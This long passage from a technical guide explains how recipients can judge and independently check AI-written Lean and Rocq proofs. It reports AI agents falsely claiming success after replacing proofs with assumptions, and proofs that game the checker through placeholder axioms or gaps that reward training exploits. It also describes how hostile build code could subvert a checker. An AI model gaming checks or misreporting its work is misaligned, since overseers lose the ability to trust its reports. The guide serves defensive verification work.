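A starting estimate of 90% is generous for a long proof. *AI for software engineering* (2025) cites a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that if each of *N* modules is independently correct with probability *p*, the whole system is correct with probability only *p*^*N*. For the ten-lemma proof in the previous section, 99% per lemma gives about 90% overall. The Riemann proof has 175,187 modules, so reaching 90% would require an error rate below about one in 1.7 million per module. No author is that reliable unaided, so high confidence in a proof of that size is reasonable only because the agents ran the checker on its parts as they wrote them.

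The rate of false reports varies between producers and is hard for outsiders to know. Philipp's agent reported success after replacing proofs with assumptions, while Succinct saw no such behavior. False reports can also occur simply because an agent fails to finish. The proving agent in *Ax-Prover* (2025) sometimes runs out of steps or stops early while errors remain, so a separate component recompiles the file and determines whether the proof passes.

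### What a partial check adds

Suppose an invalid proof contains exactly one fault, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and the checker has accepted a fraction *f* of the proof. A valid proof always gets this far, but an invalid one does so only if its fault is in the unchecked part, which has probability 1 − *f*. Getting this far therefore multiplies the odds that the proof is invalid by 1 − *f*.

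For the producer who reports success for half of the invalid proofs, the odds that the proof is invalid start at 50 to 891. If half of the check finds no error, the odds fall to 25 to 891, and the proof is 97.3% likely to be valid. If 90% of the check finds no error, they fall to 5 to 891, and the proof is 99.4% likely to be valid.

Multiplying the odds of a fault by the fraction of the proof still unchecked is optimistic, because the hardest lemmas tend to take longest to check and are also where an author is most likely to have made a mistake or left a gap. If a proof had a 94.7% chance of being valid before checking began and faults were spread evenly, passing the first 90% would raise that chance to 99.4%. If half of all faults are in the last tenth to finish, passing the first 90% only halves the odds of a fault, and the chance rises to 97.3%. The right multiplier is the share of faults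 one would expect in the unchecked part, however many lines or modules it has.

The assumption of a single fault instead understates how much confidence a partial check justifies, since a proof with several faults would probably have failed earlier. But an extra axiom or a placeholder never makes a check fail, so a recipient should look for both before relying on the check's progress.

A recipient can check the modules in any order, so they can start with the lemmas that seem most doubtful. If those pass, the recipient has more reason to trust the proof than if the same number of routine lemmas had passed.

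### Doubts that remain after acceptance

Waiting for the checker removes only the doubt about whether the proof is valid. Suppose a proof is 98% likely to be valid and its statement is 90% likely to be adequate. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. If the checker accepts the proof, that probability rises to at most 90%. Confirming that the statement is adequate would raise it to 98%, so reviewing the statement is usually a better use of the time before the verdict than monitoring the checker's log.

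The two conditions may not be independent, because weak statements are easier to prove, but this hardly affects the result. One condition has a 2% chance of failing and the other has a 10% chance. However they are related, the chance that at least one fails is between 10% and 12%, so the chance that both hold is between 88% and 90%.

A 10% doubt about a statement is not excessive. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Its tools found 398 faults that a machine can confirm, such as counterexamples, contradictory preconditions and unsound axioms. These figures don't imply a 4% error rate, because the variants overlap. The count also leaves out statements that are provable but mean something different from the original problem, which static tools cannot detect.

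A property can also be true even if its proof fails. If the second case of `readItem_safe` contained a `sorry`, the proof would be invalid, but the function would still never read outside the buffer. Rute makes the same point about an AI-written proof of the prime number theorem. The theorem was first proved more than 100 years ago, so a fault in the new proof would not make anyone doubt it. If four in five properties with invalid proofs are true anyway, a proof that is 94.7% likely to be valid leaves about a 1% chance that the property is false.

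The four-in-five share depends heavily on the program. It might be higher for code that has been heavily used for years and lower for code that an agent wrote last week. A failed proof is also a reason to examine the code, since Anthropic's agents found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove that programs were safe.

### Substitutes for the checker

#### A language model that reads the proof

A recipient without the hardware for a full check might ask a language model to read the proof instead. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, tried this informally with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, leading models at the time, without giving either access to Lean. One of the proofs was invalid but had passed its producer's checks, and both models pointed to the step that left its goal unproved. Another forum member found that o3 had also reported several errors that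 did not exist, and that Opus 4 had missed real ones, including a division that silently rounds down.

The other proof was valid, but both models rejected it. They understood the mathematical idea but could not follow a chain of tactics. The models could generally follow a few further proofs. The test is far too small to give error rates, but its errors included both false acceptance and false rejection.

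Newer studies are larger, though most concern proofs in ordinary mathematical prose:

- In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model had judged correct. Depending on the model, they agreed in 67% to 83% of cases.
- *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a false statement for which some AI systems invented algebraic facts to produce a proof. Nearly every leading model that graded these proofs gave them 0.9 out of 1.
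- *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of formal statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved nine of the pairs equivalent. In one pair the texts were identical, yet the model gave them grades of 10 and 2.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which the strongest models judged correctness well. In its own trials, smaller and cheaper models were too inaccurate or were biased towards the output of particular models.

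High scores can also overstate how well a judge can assess proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests a crude rule on human-graded proofs. The rule called a proof right only if the problem did not contain the word "triangle" and the proof contained a row of three hyphens. It was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens. A judge that has learned such patterns would not catch a bad proof written in a good style.

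A model's opinion of a proof is still evidence. Suppose the model accepts 90% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones. If a proof has a 94.7% chance of being valid, the model's approval raises that chance to 98.2%, and its rejection lowers it to 72%, so a rejected proof is still probably valid. The most useful part of a rejection is the step the model flagged, because the recipient can run the checker on that lemma next.

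#### Several models that agree

Three reviewers of this kind would raise the figure from 94.7% to 99.8% if their errors were independent. If all three make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, and the figure stays at the 98.2% reached after the first review. Real reviewers are somewhere in between. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different judges to select the best of several proofs, the combination generally did no better than the best single judge. Agreement between copies of one model deserves even less weight, for the reasons Philipp's six reviews illustrated.

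#### Tests

Tests examine the program, not the proof, so passing them is only weak evidence that the proof is valid. They provide evidence that the property is true, and they can reveal that the statement leaves something out, as they did for the faulty FrodoKEM code. But tests cover only some inputs, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues note in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), so a recipient who worries about rare inputs from an attacker cannot use a longer test run in place of the unfinished proof check.

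### Optimisation against the checker

The calculations so far assume that a producer makes false reports by accident and at a fixed rate. That assumption fails when an AI system is trained against a checker or searches for proofs that the checker will accept. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the checker's acceptance earns the reward, training favours anything the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit a gap in the check, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

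Search has a similar effect without any training. Suppose that one in 1,000 attempts to prove a false statement gets through a gap in the check. A search that makes 1,000 such attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Most attempts in a search also go to statements that are false or very hard, because the easy true ones are soon proved. A recipient who sees only the successful attempt cannot tell how many came before it.

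Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured such false successes on 659 competition problems. For one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, some proofs compiled and contained no visible `sorry`, but Lean's list of axioms showed that they depended on the placeholder axiom. An audit of that list removed them:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparent successes | Left after the audit |
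|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent successes were false, but the same audit found no false successes for the two other models in the study. The results show that the rate depends on the model that wrote the proof and on the strength of the check, so they do not support a single rate for all AI-written proofs. The number of false successes grew with more attempts and with guided search, but Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search method caused the increase.

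Producers can reduce the problem by auditing what they reward. Ma and colleagues trained models on verified code using a score in which an integrity audit takes precedence over the verifier. The audit compares the specification with the original and looks for assumptions used in place of proofs. A complete proof of the unchanged specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A proof that succeeds only because the model altered the specification scores below 0. One that assumes what it should have proved scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. The list of required obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model cannot earn points by setting itself trivial ones. A producer who trains this way deserves more trust, though an audit can penalise only the shortcuts its designers anticipated.

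GasStationManager proposes canaries as another safeguard for training. These are statements known to be false, so if the model "proves" one, the check has a gap. Another participant in the discussion objected that a model may not attempt an obviously false statement, so canaries have to be subtle. Developers who discard every model caught this way may also end up with one that avoids the canaries and exploits the gap elsewhere.

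Recipients can use the same idea to estimate a producer's rate of false reports. They can plant bugs in a program, such as the wrong comparison in `badRead`, and ask the producer's system to prove each faulty version safe. If the true rate were 10%, 30 such requests would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one false report. Thirty requests without a false report are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10% for faults of this kind.

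### From a proof to a reliability claim

An operator who knows how likely a proof is to be valid still doesn't know how often the software will fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed a way to connect the two. The problem came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is simple and hard-wired, and might have no design faults.

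Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, and "possibly perfect" if there is evidence for this but no certainty. An assessor can then express confidence in the system as a probability of imperfection.

Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The probability that both fail on the same demand is at most *p*A × *p*B. We can multiply the two because imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple system's design and, once both probabilities are known, it gives no further information about whether the complex system will fail on a particular demand. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems would give too low a result, since a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. The bound is cautious because it assumes that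 an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

Assessors then add a term *C* for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the shared requirements. Littlewood and Rushby's example uses 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *p*B:

```
C + pA × pB = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002
```

That is one failure in 50,000 demands. They consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple systems with very thorough assurance.

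They also explain that a program with a valid proof may still be imperfect because its specification may be flawed. The probability that a proved program is perfect is therefore the probability that its proof is valid and its statement adequate. In the example above this was 88.2%, so the probability of imperfection is 11.8%, well outside their credible range.

Suppose the program reads messages inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and fails to contain a problem once in 1,000 demands. With the same value for *C*, the bounds are:

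| Situation | Bound on harmful failures per demand |
|---|---|
| Check unfinished, sandbox in place | 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,800 |
| Proof accepted, sandbox in place | 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,100 |
| Proof accepted, sandbox removed | 0.1, or 1 in 10 |

The last figure is a worst case that would hold only if an imperfect program failed on every demand. Still, in this comparison, acceptance changes the bound only slightly, while removing the sandbox makes it almost a thousand times worse.

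These figures apply to random demands, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds an input that escapes the sandbox can use it every time, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 is no longer meaningful. The probability of perfection is not affected, because perfect software withstands every input. Testing cannot show that software does this. According to Littlewood and Rushby, it can support failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and only if the test inputs resemble real use and the testers can reliably recognise a failure.

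Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, extend the reasoning to long periods of use. If software is free of faults with probability *p*, and otherwise fails on each demand with probability *q*, its chance of surviving *n* independent demands is:

```
p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ
```

If the probability *p* that the program has no faults is 88.2%, and the probability *q* that a faulty program fails on any given demand is one in 5,000, the program has a 97.9% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, 89.8% for 10,000, and 88.2% for 100,000. A short trial is therefore likely to go well even if the software is faulty, while survival over a long period depends almost entirely on whether it has any faults.

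Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how aircraft certification can work. An aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, but a successful type will make tens of millions of flights. The initial evidence only has to cover the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next period, when more aircraft are flying. A software team can expand a release in the same way while a proof check is running.

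### Provisional use

Delay has costs too, so the question for a recipient is whether the rest of the check could prevent enough harm to justify waiting. That depends on the chance that the check would expose a harmful fault, and on how much damage the fault could do before someone could undo the release. Uses that are easy to reverse can start early:

| Use | Before acceptance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
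| Reporting a bug found while writing the proof | Yes | Anyone can confirm it by running the program on the input |
| Reviewing the statement and program model | Yes | The work is needed whatever the verdict |
| Running the software in a test environment | Yes | A failure harms no users |
| Serving a small share of users, with a quick way back | Usually | The possible damage is limited |
| Removing a run-time check that the proof makes redundant | No | The check protects users if the proof is invalid |
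| Installing the software on devices that cannot be updated | No | Nobody can undo it |
| Describing the software as "verified" | No | Others may rely on the word and drop their own precautions |

Existing defences, including sandboxes, memory limits, monitoring and the previous version of the software, should stay in place while the check is unfinished. The producer can give an itemised status, like those in the previous section, instead of "verified".

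A provisional release also needs an end date and a plan for each possible result of the check. If the checker rejects a lemma, the team should review the code it concerns and, if they cannot quickly rule out a real bug, return to the old version. If the checker times out, the release stays provisional.

#### A worked release decision

A company wants to replace its message parser with a new one that comes with an AI-written proof that it never reads outside the buffer. The proof is from the producer who reports success for half of all invalid proofs. The company's own checker has accepted 90% of the lemmas and needs three more days for the hardest ones. If half of all faults would be in those remaining lemmas, the chance that the proof is invalid is 2.7%. If the property is actually false for one in five invalid proofs, there is a 0.55% chance that the parser is unsafe and the check will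 warn of it.

An exploited flaw would cost 5 million euros, and each day of delay costs 2,000 euros. The cautious assumption is that attackers would find any flaw.

| Release | Expected loss from releasing now | Expected loss from waiting three days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To devices that cannot be updated | 0.55% of €5 million, about €27,000 | €6,000 | Wait |
| To a few servers, where damage cannot exceed €50,000 | 0.55% of €50,000, about €270 | €6,000 | Release provisionally |
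| As a patch for a bug that attackers are already using | About €27,000 | About €1.4 million | Release now |

The decision to wait in the first row depends on the assumption that faults are more likely in the last few lemmas than elsewhere. Under the more optimistic assumption that they are equally likely anywhere in the proof, the chance that the proof is invalid would be only 0.56%, the expected loss would fall to about €5,600, and releasing at once would look slightly cheaper than waiting.

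The table leaves out the risk that the statement misses something important, because waiting for the checker does not change that risk. For devices that cannot be updated, a 10% chance of such an omission would outweigh every other risk here. The company should use the three days to review the statement, and should not release until that review is finished, even if the checker has finished.

In the last row, attackers are exploiting a bug in the old parser, and the company estimates a 10% chance of a serious breach each day. Over three days, that is a 27% chance of a breach and about €1.4 million in expected losses. Waiting would make sense only if the daily risk were below roughly 0.2%. Most security patches ship without any proof, so an unfinished check is no reason to delay this one. The company should confirm that the patch stops the known attack, run its usual tests, keep the sandbox,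 and announce a patched parser without calling it verified. The check continues after the release, and if it rejects one of the remaining lemmas, the company will know where to look for a possible bug.

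## Running an independent check and reading the result

After an independent check, the recipient no longer has to rely on the producer's report. Lean's current manual recommends a tool called Comparator for unreviewed AI-written proofs, which it treats as possibly malicious. This is a precaution and doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

### The steps in order

| Step | Lean | Rocq |
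|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin versions and hash the sources | `lean-toolchain`, `lake-manifest.json`, `sha256sum` | The versions of Rocq and of every library, `sha256sum` |
| 2. Keep your own copy of the statement | A file with the theorem and `sorry` as its proof | A file that defines the statement as a proposition |
| 3. Build in a sandbox | `lake build` | `make` or `dune build` |
| 4. Search for placeholders | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` | `Admitted`, `admit`, `Axiom`, `Parameter` |
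| 5. List the axioms | `#print axioms readItem_safe` | `Print Assumptions readItem_safe.` |
| 6. Replay the proof in a fresh process | `lake check` | `rocqchk` |
| 7. Compare the proved statement with your copy | Comparator | Prove your copy from the producer's theorem |
| 8. Repeat with an external kernel | `lake check --paranoid`, or Comparator with nanoda | Rocq does not ship one |

**Versions and hashes.** The two Lean files in step 1 specify the Lean release and the exact version of each library. The recipient should not update the libraries before the build, because that would test a different project. Libraries that arrive already compiled need a separate check. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland ruled out an altered Mathlib by comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from its dependencies, byte for byte, with the official copies.

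Rute (2025) points out in *A better Lean checker* that opening a Lean file in an editor can run the file author's code, just as building it can. In the same thread, Niels Voss warned that such code could modify the Lean installation so that it always accepts certain proofs. Rocq has the same problem because its plugins and build files also run code. It is therefore safest to run the build in a disposable virtual machine with no network access, passwords or signing keys. A plain text viewer is enough for reading the files before the build.

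A text search takes seconds, but it can miss a placeholder that a macro generates, and a hit may be harmless. For software, it is mainly useful for finding the Lean attributes `implemented_by` and `extern`, which replace a definition with other code when the program runs. If `readItem` had such a replacement, the theorem would be about the definition, but the program would run the replacement. Voss notes that Lean's own libraries contain hundreds of these replacements and that Lean doesn't track them as it tracks axioms.

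Lean's axiom list also shows placeholders that a search misses. But the command that prints the list runs with the producer's code loaded, and Voss points out that this code could change the output. The list is useful as a quick first check, but the final answer should come from the exported proof.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the program that writes the export. According to *Export format*, an external checker examines the file's contents and can print the statements back in readable form. Replaying the proof in a fresh process matters because code that runs next to the kernel can interfere with it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a soundness bug that required hostile code in the same process and did not affect Comparator.

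`rocqchk`, formerly `coqchk`, is a separate program that rechecks Rocq's compiled files and the libraries they use. It does not load the author's plugins. But it shares much of its code with Rocq's kernel, so it counts as a fresh run and not as an external kernel.

**The comparison in Rocq.** The reviewer can write a short file for this. `ReaderSpec` contains the reviewer's definitions, which the producer's proof must import:

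```
Require Import ReaderSpec.
Definition my_copy : Prop :=
  forall buf i, readItem buf i <> OutOfRange.

Require Producer.Main.
Theorem confirmed : my_copy.
Proof. exact Producer.Main.readItem_safe. Qed.
Print Assumptions confirmed.
```

Rocq reads `my_copy` before it loads any of the producer's files, so their notations cannot change its meaning. The proof succeeds only if the two statements are the same after Rocq unfolds the definitions. If the theorem uses no axioms, the last line prints `Closed under the global context`.

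### Buzzard's four questions

In the Xena post on AI-written mathematics, Buzzard organises the work as four questions about a Lean project:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Human review and step 2 |
| Does the code compile? | Steps 1 and 3 |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Steps 4, 5 and 7 |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Step 8 |

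The replay in step 6 supports the third question, because it catches theorems that entered Lean's records without a kernel check.

The Lean community answered the questions one by one for the Riemann proof. To answer the third, volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two separate tools then confirmed that the proof's theorem matched the statement in that file.

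A project can do well on the last question and badly on the first. When Artificial Wasteland applied all four to its 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted every file. But running more kernels would not have revealed that 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, or the problems in another 20 passages that the reviewing agents listed for later attention. In most of those 20, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing that the definition stood for.

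### How Comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote *Comparator* to judge language models' proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. It has been available as the command `lake comparator` since Lean 4.36. It takes two files. The recipient writes the challenge file, which contains the definitions and the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The producer supplies the solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof.

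For the buffer theorem, the challenge file consists of `Outcome`, `rawRead` and `readItem` from the first section, followed by:

```
theorem readItem_safe (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) :
    readItem buf i ≠ .outOfRange := by
  sorry
```

A configuration file tells Comparator what to compare and which axioms to allow:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["readItem_safe"],
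  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It checks that every declaration used in the challenge's statement is identical in the solution.
4. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
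5. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, with the last setting above, in nanoda.

The comparison covers definitions as well as the theorem line. If the solution kept the line but changed `readItem` to always return `refused`, the theorem would be easy to prove, but Comparator would reject the solution.

Comparator works on exports because Lean loads its compiled files straight into memory, so someone could use a deliberately malformed file to attack the program that reads it. The sandbox lets the build write to very little of the file system but read all of it, which is another reason to keep passwords and keys off the machine.

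The check still relies on several assumptions. The recipient must control the challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build configuration. The sandbox must work, and at least one of the kernels must check the proof correctly. The recipient must not have built the solution in the same place beforehand, because that build could have altered the challenge.

Rute and Henson (2025) discussed whether that last rule matters in practice. One commenter described it as protection against hacking too sophisticated for the AI systems of the time. Henson did not see why people hesitated, since they could delete the build folder or use a fresh automated test machine. The rule takes so little effort to follow that the argument doesn't need to be settled. A fresh machine is the better option, because deleting the build folder doesn't undo changes to source files or to Lean itself.

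#### Definitions that the producer fills in

Sometimes the recipient wants the producer to write the function as well as the proof. Comparator allows this with "definition holes", which are definitions with `sorry` as their body. It checks the hole's name and type, but not what the producer puts in it.

If the challenge leaves `readItem` open, the producer could submit a function that refuses every request, and the safety theorem would still hold. Comparator's documentation therefore calls for an additional check of every such solution, possibly by a person. A recipient can avoid part of the problem by adding a second theorem to the challenge, for example that `readItem` returns the right byte whenever the index is in range.

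### Other tools for the same job

*SafeVerify* is an older tool that also compares a target file with a submission. It replays both files through the kernel, then compares names, statements and definitions, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. By default it does not replay the submission's imports. The user has to run the build and supply the sandbox. With the option `--disallow-partial`, it rejects functions that Lean cannot show to terminate. This is useful for software because a function that only loops forever trivially satisfies the property of never reading outside a buffer.

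`lean4checker` replays compiled files through Lean's kernel, and its `--fresh` option also replays their imports. Recent Lean releases include a similar program, `leanchecker`. Neither compares the theorem with the recipient's own copy. Rute describes a bug that once let the AI prover DeepSeek submit "proofs" of theorems that Lean had never added to its records. `lean4checker` could not have caught this, because it has no list of the theorems that should be there.

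The command `lake check`, introduced in Lean 4.35, exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. According to de Moura, with `--paranoid` it also runs four other kernels and a version of Lean's kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The command is easy to run because it needs no challenge file, but it cannot detect whether the producer changed the statement.

`lake check` lists the axioms for everything in the export, including Lean's own library, so the list can include axioms that a particular theorem doesn't use. Artificial Wasteland ran the command on a project whose only theorem used no axioms, and it still listed all three standard ones. To find out what one theorem depends on, the recipient has to check that theorem's axioms separately.

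### What each check catches

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build without warnings | Failed steps, and placeholders in the files it compiles | Extra axioms, altered statements, proofs that bypassed the kernel |
| Text search | Visible placeholders, axioms and run-time replacements | Anything that a macro generates |
| `#print axioms`, `Print Assumptions` | Placeholders and extra axioms anywhere below the theorem | Altered statements, proofs that bypassed the kernel |
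| `lean4checker --fresh`, `leanchecker --fresh` | Proofs that bypassed the kernel | Placeholders, extra axioms, altered or missing theorems |
| `rocqchk` | Compiled files with invalid proofs | Altered statements, bugs it shares with Rocq's kernel |
| `lake check --paranoid` | Proofs that bypassed the kernel, bugs in a single kernel | Altered statements |
| SafeVerify | Placeholders, extra axioms, altered statements, bypassed checks in the submitted file | Hostile build code, faults in imports, kernel bugs |
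| Comparator with nanoda | All of these except run-time replacements and bugs that both kernels share | A wrong challenge file, an escape from the sandbox |

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested part of this table with seven tiny Lean files, one correct and six flawed. All seven built successfully. The axiom list exposed two of the flawed files, one with a false axiom and one with a placeholder. A replay exposed another, which had switched off the kernel check.

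The remaining three passed every automated check, including nanoda. One did arithmetic in a number system with only one number, one redefined the plus sign, and one used a wrong definition of "prime". Sonny didn't run Comparator on them, but it would reject the redefined plus sign if the recipient's challenge used the ordinary one. If the recipient had copied the wrong definition of "prime" into the challenge, however, Comparator would find a match.

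Not every user needs the strictest check. In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey objected that a full replay suits a high-profile result but takes too long for a training loop or an automatic grader. A recipient who checks a proof once before relying on it usually has time for a full replay.

### Four results for the buffer theorem

The samples below follow SafeVerify's documented output. The version and the numbers of declarations are illustrative.

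A clean pass looks like this:

```
Currently running on Lean v4.36.0
Running SafeVerify on target file: Challenge.olean
  and submission file: Solution.olean.
------------------
Replaying Challenge.olean
Finished setting up the environment.
Finished replay. Found 24 declarations.
------------------
Replaying Solution.olean
Finished setting up the environment.
Finished replay. Found 24 declarations.
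------------------
Finished.
```

For the second result, suppose the producer has declared the false axiom from the first section, that every index lies inside every buffer. SafeVerify reports:

```
Found a problem in Solution.olean with declaration
  readItem_safe: uses disallowed axioms
```

Lean's own command then gives the axiom's name:

```
'readItem_safe' depends on axioms: [propext, index_in_range]
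```

The third result is a changed statement. If the producer has added the precondition `i < buf.size` to the theorem, the message is:

```
Found a problem in Solution.olean with declaration
  readItem_safe: theorem type mismatch
```

If the producer has left the theorem line alone and changed the function, the message names the function:

```
Found a problem in Solution.olean with declaration
  readItem: definition type or value mismatch
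```

The buffer proof is far too small to time out. For the fourth result, suppose it is part of a large project and the recipient has set a limit of six hours:

```
$ timeout 6h lake exe safe_verify Challenge.olean Solution.olean
...
Replaying Solution.olean
$ echo $?
124
```

The code 124 comes from the Linux `timeout` command and means that time ran out. SafeVerify itself returned no verdict.

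| Result | What the recipient can say | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | The theorem in the challenge file follows from the standard axioms, according to this kernel | Run an external kernel and record the result |
| Unexpected axiom | The theorem follows if the axiom is true | Read the axiom and ask for a proof of it |
| Changed statement | The producer has not proved the requested theorem, but may have proved another | Review the new statement, or ask for a proof of the original |
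| Timeout | Nothing new about the proof | Find out which limit the run reached |

An unexpected axiom can be legitimate. For example, a proof about a program that calls the operating system may need an axiom describing how the system responds. If the recipient has reviewed that axiom and considers it true, they can add it to the list of permitted axioms. The axiom `index_in_range` would fail such a review.

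### Timeouts, memory failures and rejections

If a run stops early, the proof has been neither accepted nor rejected. Scripts often fail to distinguish an early stop from a rejection because they treat any nonzero exit code as a failure. In July 2026, Axiom Math (2026) changed its Lean checking service to report timeouts and exhausted memory as separate errors instead of a generic error.

The right response depends on which limit the run reached. A faster machine may finish a run that reached a time limit, but it will stop at the same point if the limit was on the number of steps, so the recipient has to raise that limit. Raising it let lean4lean finish the five Riemann modules it had not finished at first. If memory ran out, the recipient can use a larger machine or download an export and skip the build. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory to run Comparator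 on the export.

Exit codes mean different things in different checkers, so the recipient has to read the log. In Sonny's test, `leanchecker` rejected the file with the disabled kernel check and returned code 1. Nanoda crashed on the same file with code 101, so a crash can mean that a proof is invalid. In Sutherland's record, con-leche's code 2 meant "declined", which is not a rejection.

A version mismatch between the checker and the proof can also cause an apparent rejection. The copy of lean4lean in Lean 4.36 stopped on the Riemann proof with the message `unknown constant 'Decidable.intro'`. The proof used Lean 4.33, and Lean 4.35 rebuilt the basic definition of `Decidable`, so the checker was probably looking for a constant that did not exist in the older release, although the message alone suggests a fault in the proof. Rocq gives similar errors when compiled files come from different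 versions, such as a message that one library "makes inconsistent assumptions" about another.

Before reporting a rejection, the recipient should therefore confirm four things:

- The checker supports the Lean release that the proof uses.
- The hash of the export matches the expected one, so the file is not damaged or incomplete.
- The log names a declaration that failed to type-check.
- A second run gives the same result.

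If all four hold, the proof is probably invalid as it stands, though the property may still be true. The producer can use the declaration's name to find where to look. If one kernel accepts the proof and another rejects it, and the versions are right, the recipient should treat the result as open and report it to Lean's developers, who have asked to hear about such cases.

### Changes between releases

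Lean changes often. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* (2026) lists ten releases between mid-June and mid-November 2026. One of the two Artificial Wasteland files that stopped compiling broke in Lean 4.33 because a tactic began handling an expression differently. The other broke in 4.35, when `Decidable` changed. The site repaired both without altering any statement.

Artificial Wasteland uses a one-line theorem about remainders to explain why its axiom lists changed. Lean 4.35 lists two standard axioms for the theorem, and Lean 4.36 lists a third, `Classical.choice`. The theorem relies on a basic fact about equality that Lean finds by searching its library. Lean 4.36 no longer contains the version that the search used to find, so the search now finds another version, whose proof uses `Classical.choice`.

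The theorem means the same as before. A recipient who permits all three standard axioms will see no difference, but one who promised to use only two has to repair the proof or change the promise. The site's published commands still finished with exit code 0, so a script that checked only the exit code would not have detected the change.

Lean has also changed how it marks proofs that run calculations as compiled code. Up to version 4.28, it marked all of them with a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, the usual tactics create a separate axiom for each calculation, so a script that searches for the old name will miss newer proofs. It is safer to list the permitted axioms and reject all others, as Comparator and SafeVerify do.

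Building with the release that the project names avoids most of these problems. The kernel used for the check can be newer, because the proof is exported to a file and checked separately from the build. Sutherland built the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1 and ran Comparator from 4.36 on the result. A recipient can therefore check an old proof with a kernel that has the latest fixes, provided the newer tools can read the exported file.

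### Recording and reporting the check

Someone else should be able to repeat the check from the record alone. For the buffer theorem, a complete record could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theorem | `readItem_safe` |
| Sources | Git commit `4e1b…`, SHA-256 `9f2c…` |
| Recipient's statement | `Challenge.lean`, SHA-256 `71da…` |
| Export | SHA-256 of the unpacked file, `c03e…` |
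| Versions | Lean 4.36.0, no other libraries, Comparator as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 |
| Kernels | Lean 4.36.0 accepted, nanoda 0.4.19 accepted |
| Axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Limits and duration | No limit reached, 40 seconds |
| Who, where and when | The company's platform team, on its own virtual machine, 5 December 2026 |
| Logs | Complete output and exit codes of both kernels |

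Kernel versions are an essential part of the record of a check because a later bug report may affect them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a soundness bug in Lean's kernel that also affected Comparator but not nanoda. If the record shows a check with only an older Lean kernel, the check needs repeating.

The hash should be of the export, not only of the compiled files. Maier reports that one module of the Riemann proof compiles slightly differently from build to build, although the proof stays the same. A second build, isolated from the network and the rest of the machine, produced exactly the same export as the first. Matching exports are therefore better evidence than matching compiled files that two people have checked the same proof.

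The record should also name any AI system that ran the check. According to Sutherland's page, the checks ran with Claude Code. An agent's summary of a check is another report that could be wrong, but a log with hashes and exit codes lets others compare results.

A report of the result should name the theorem and its limits. For the buffer example, it could read:

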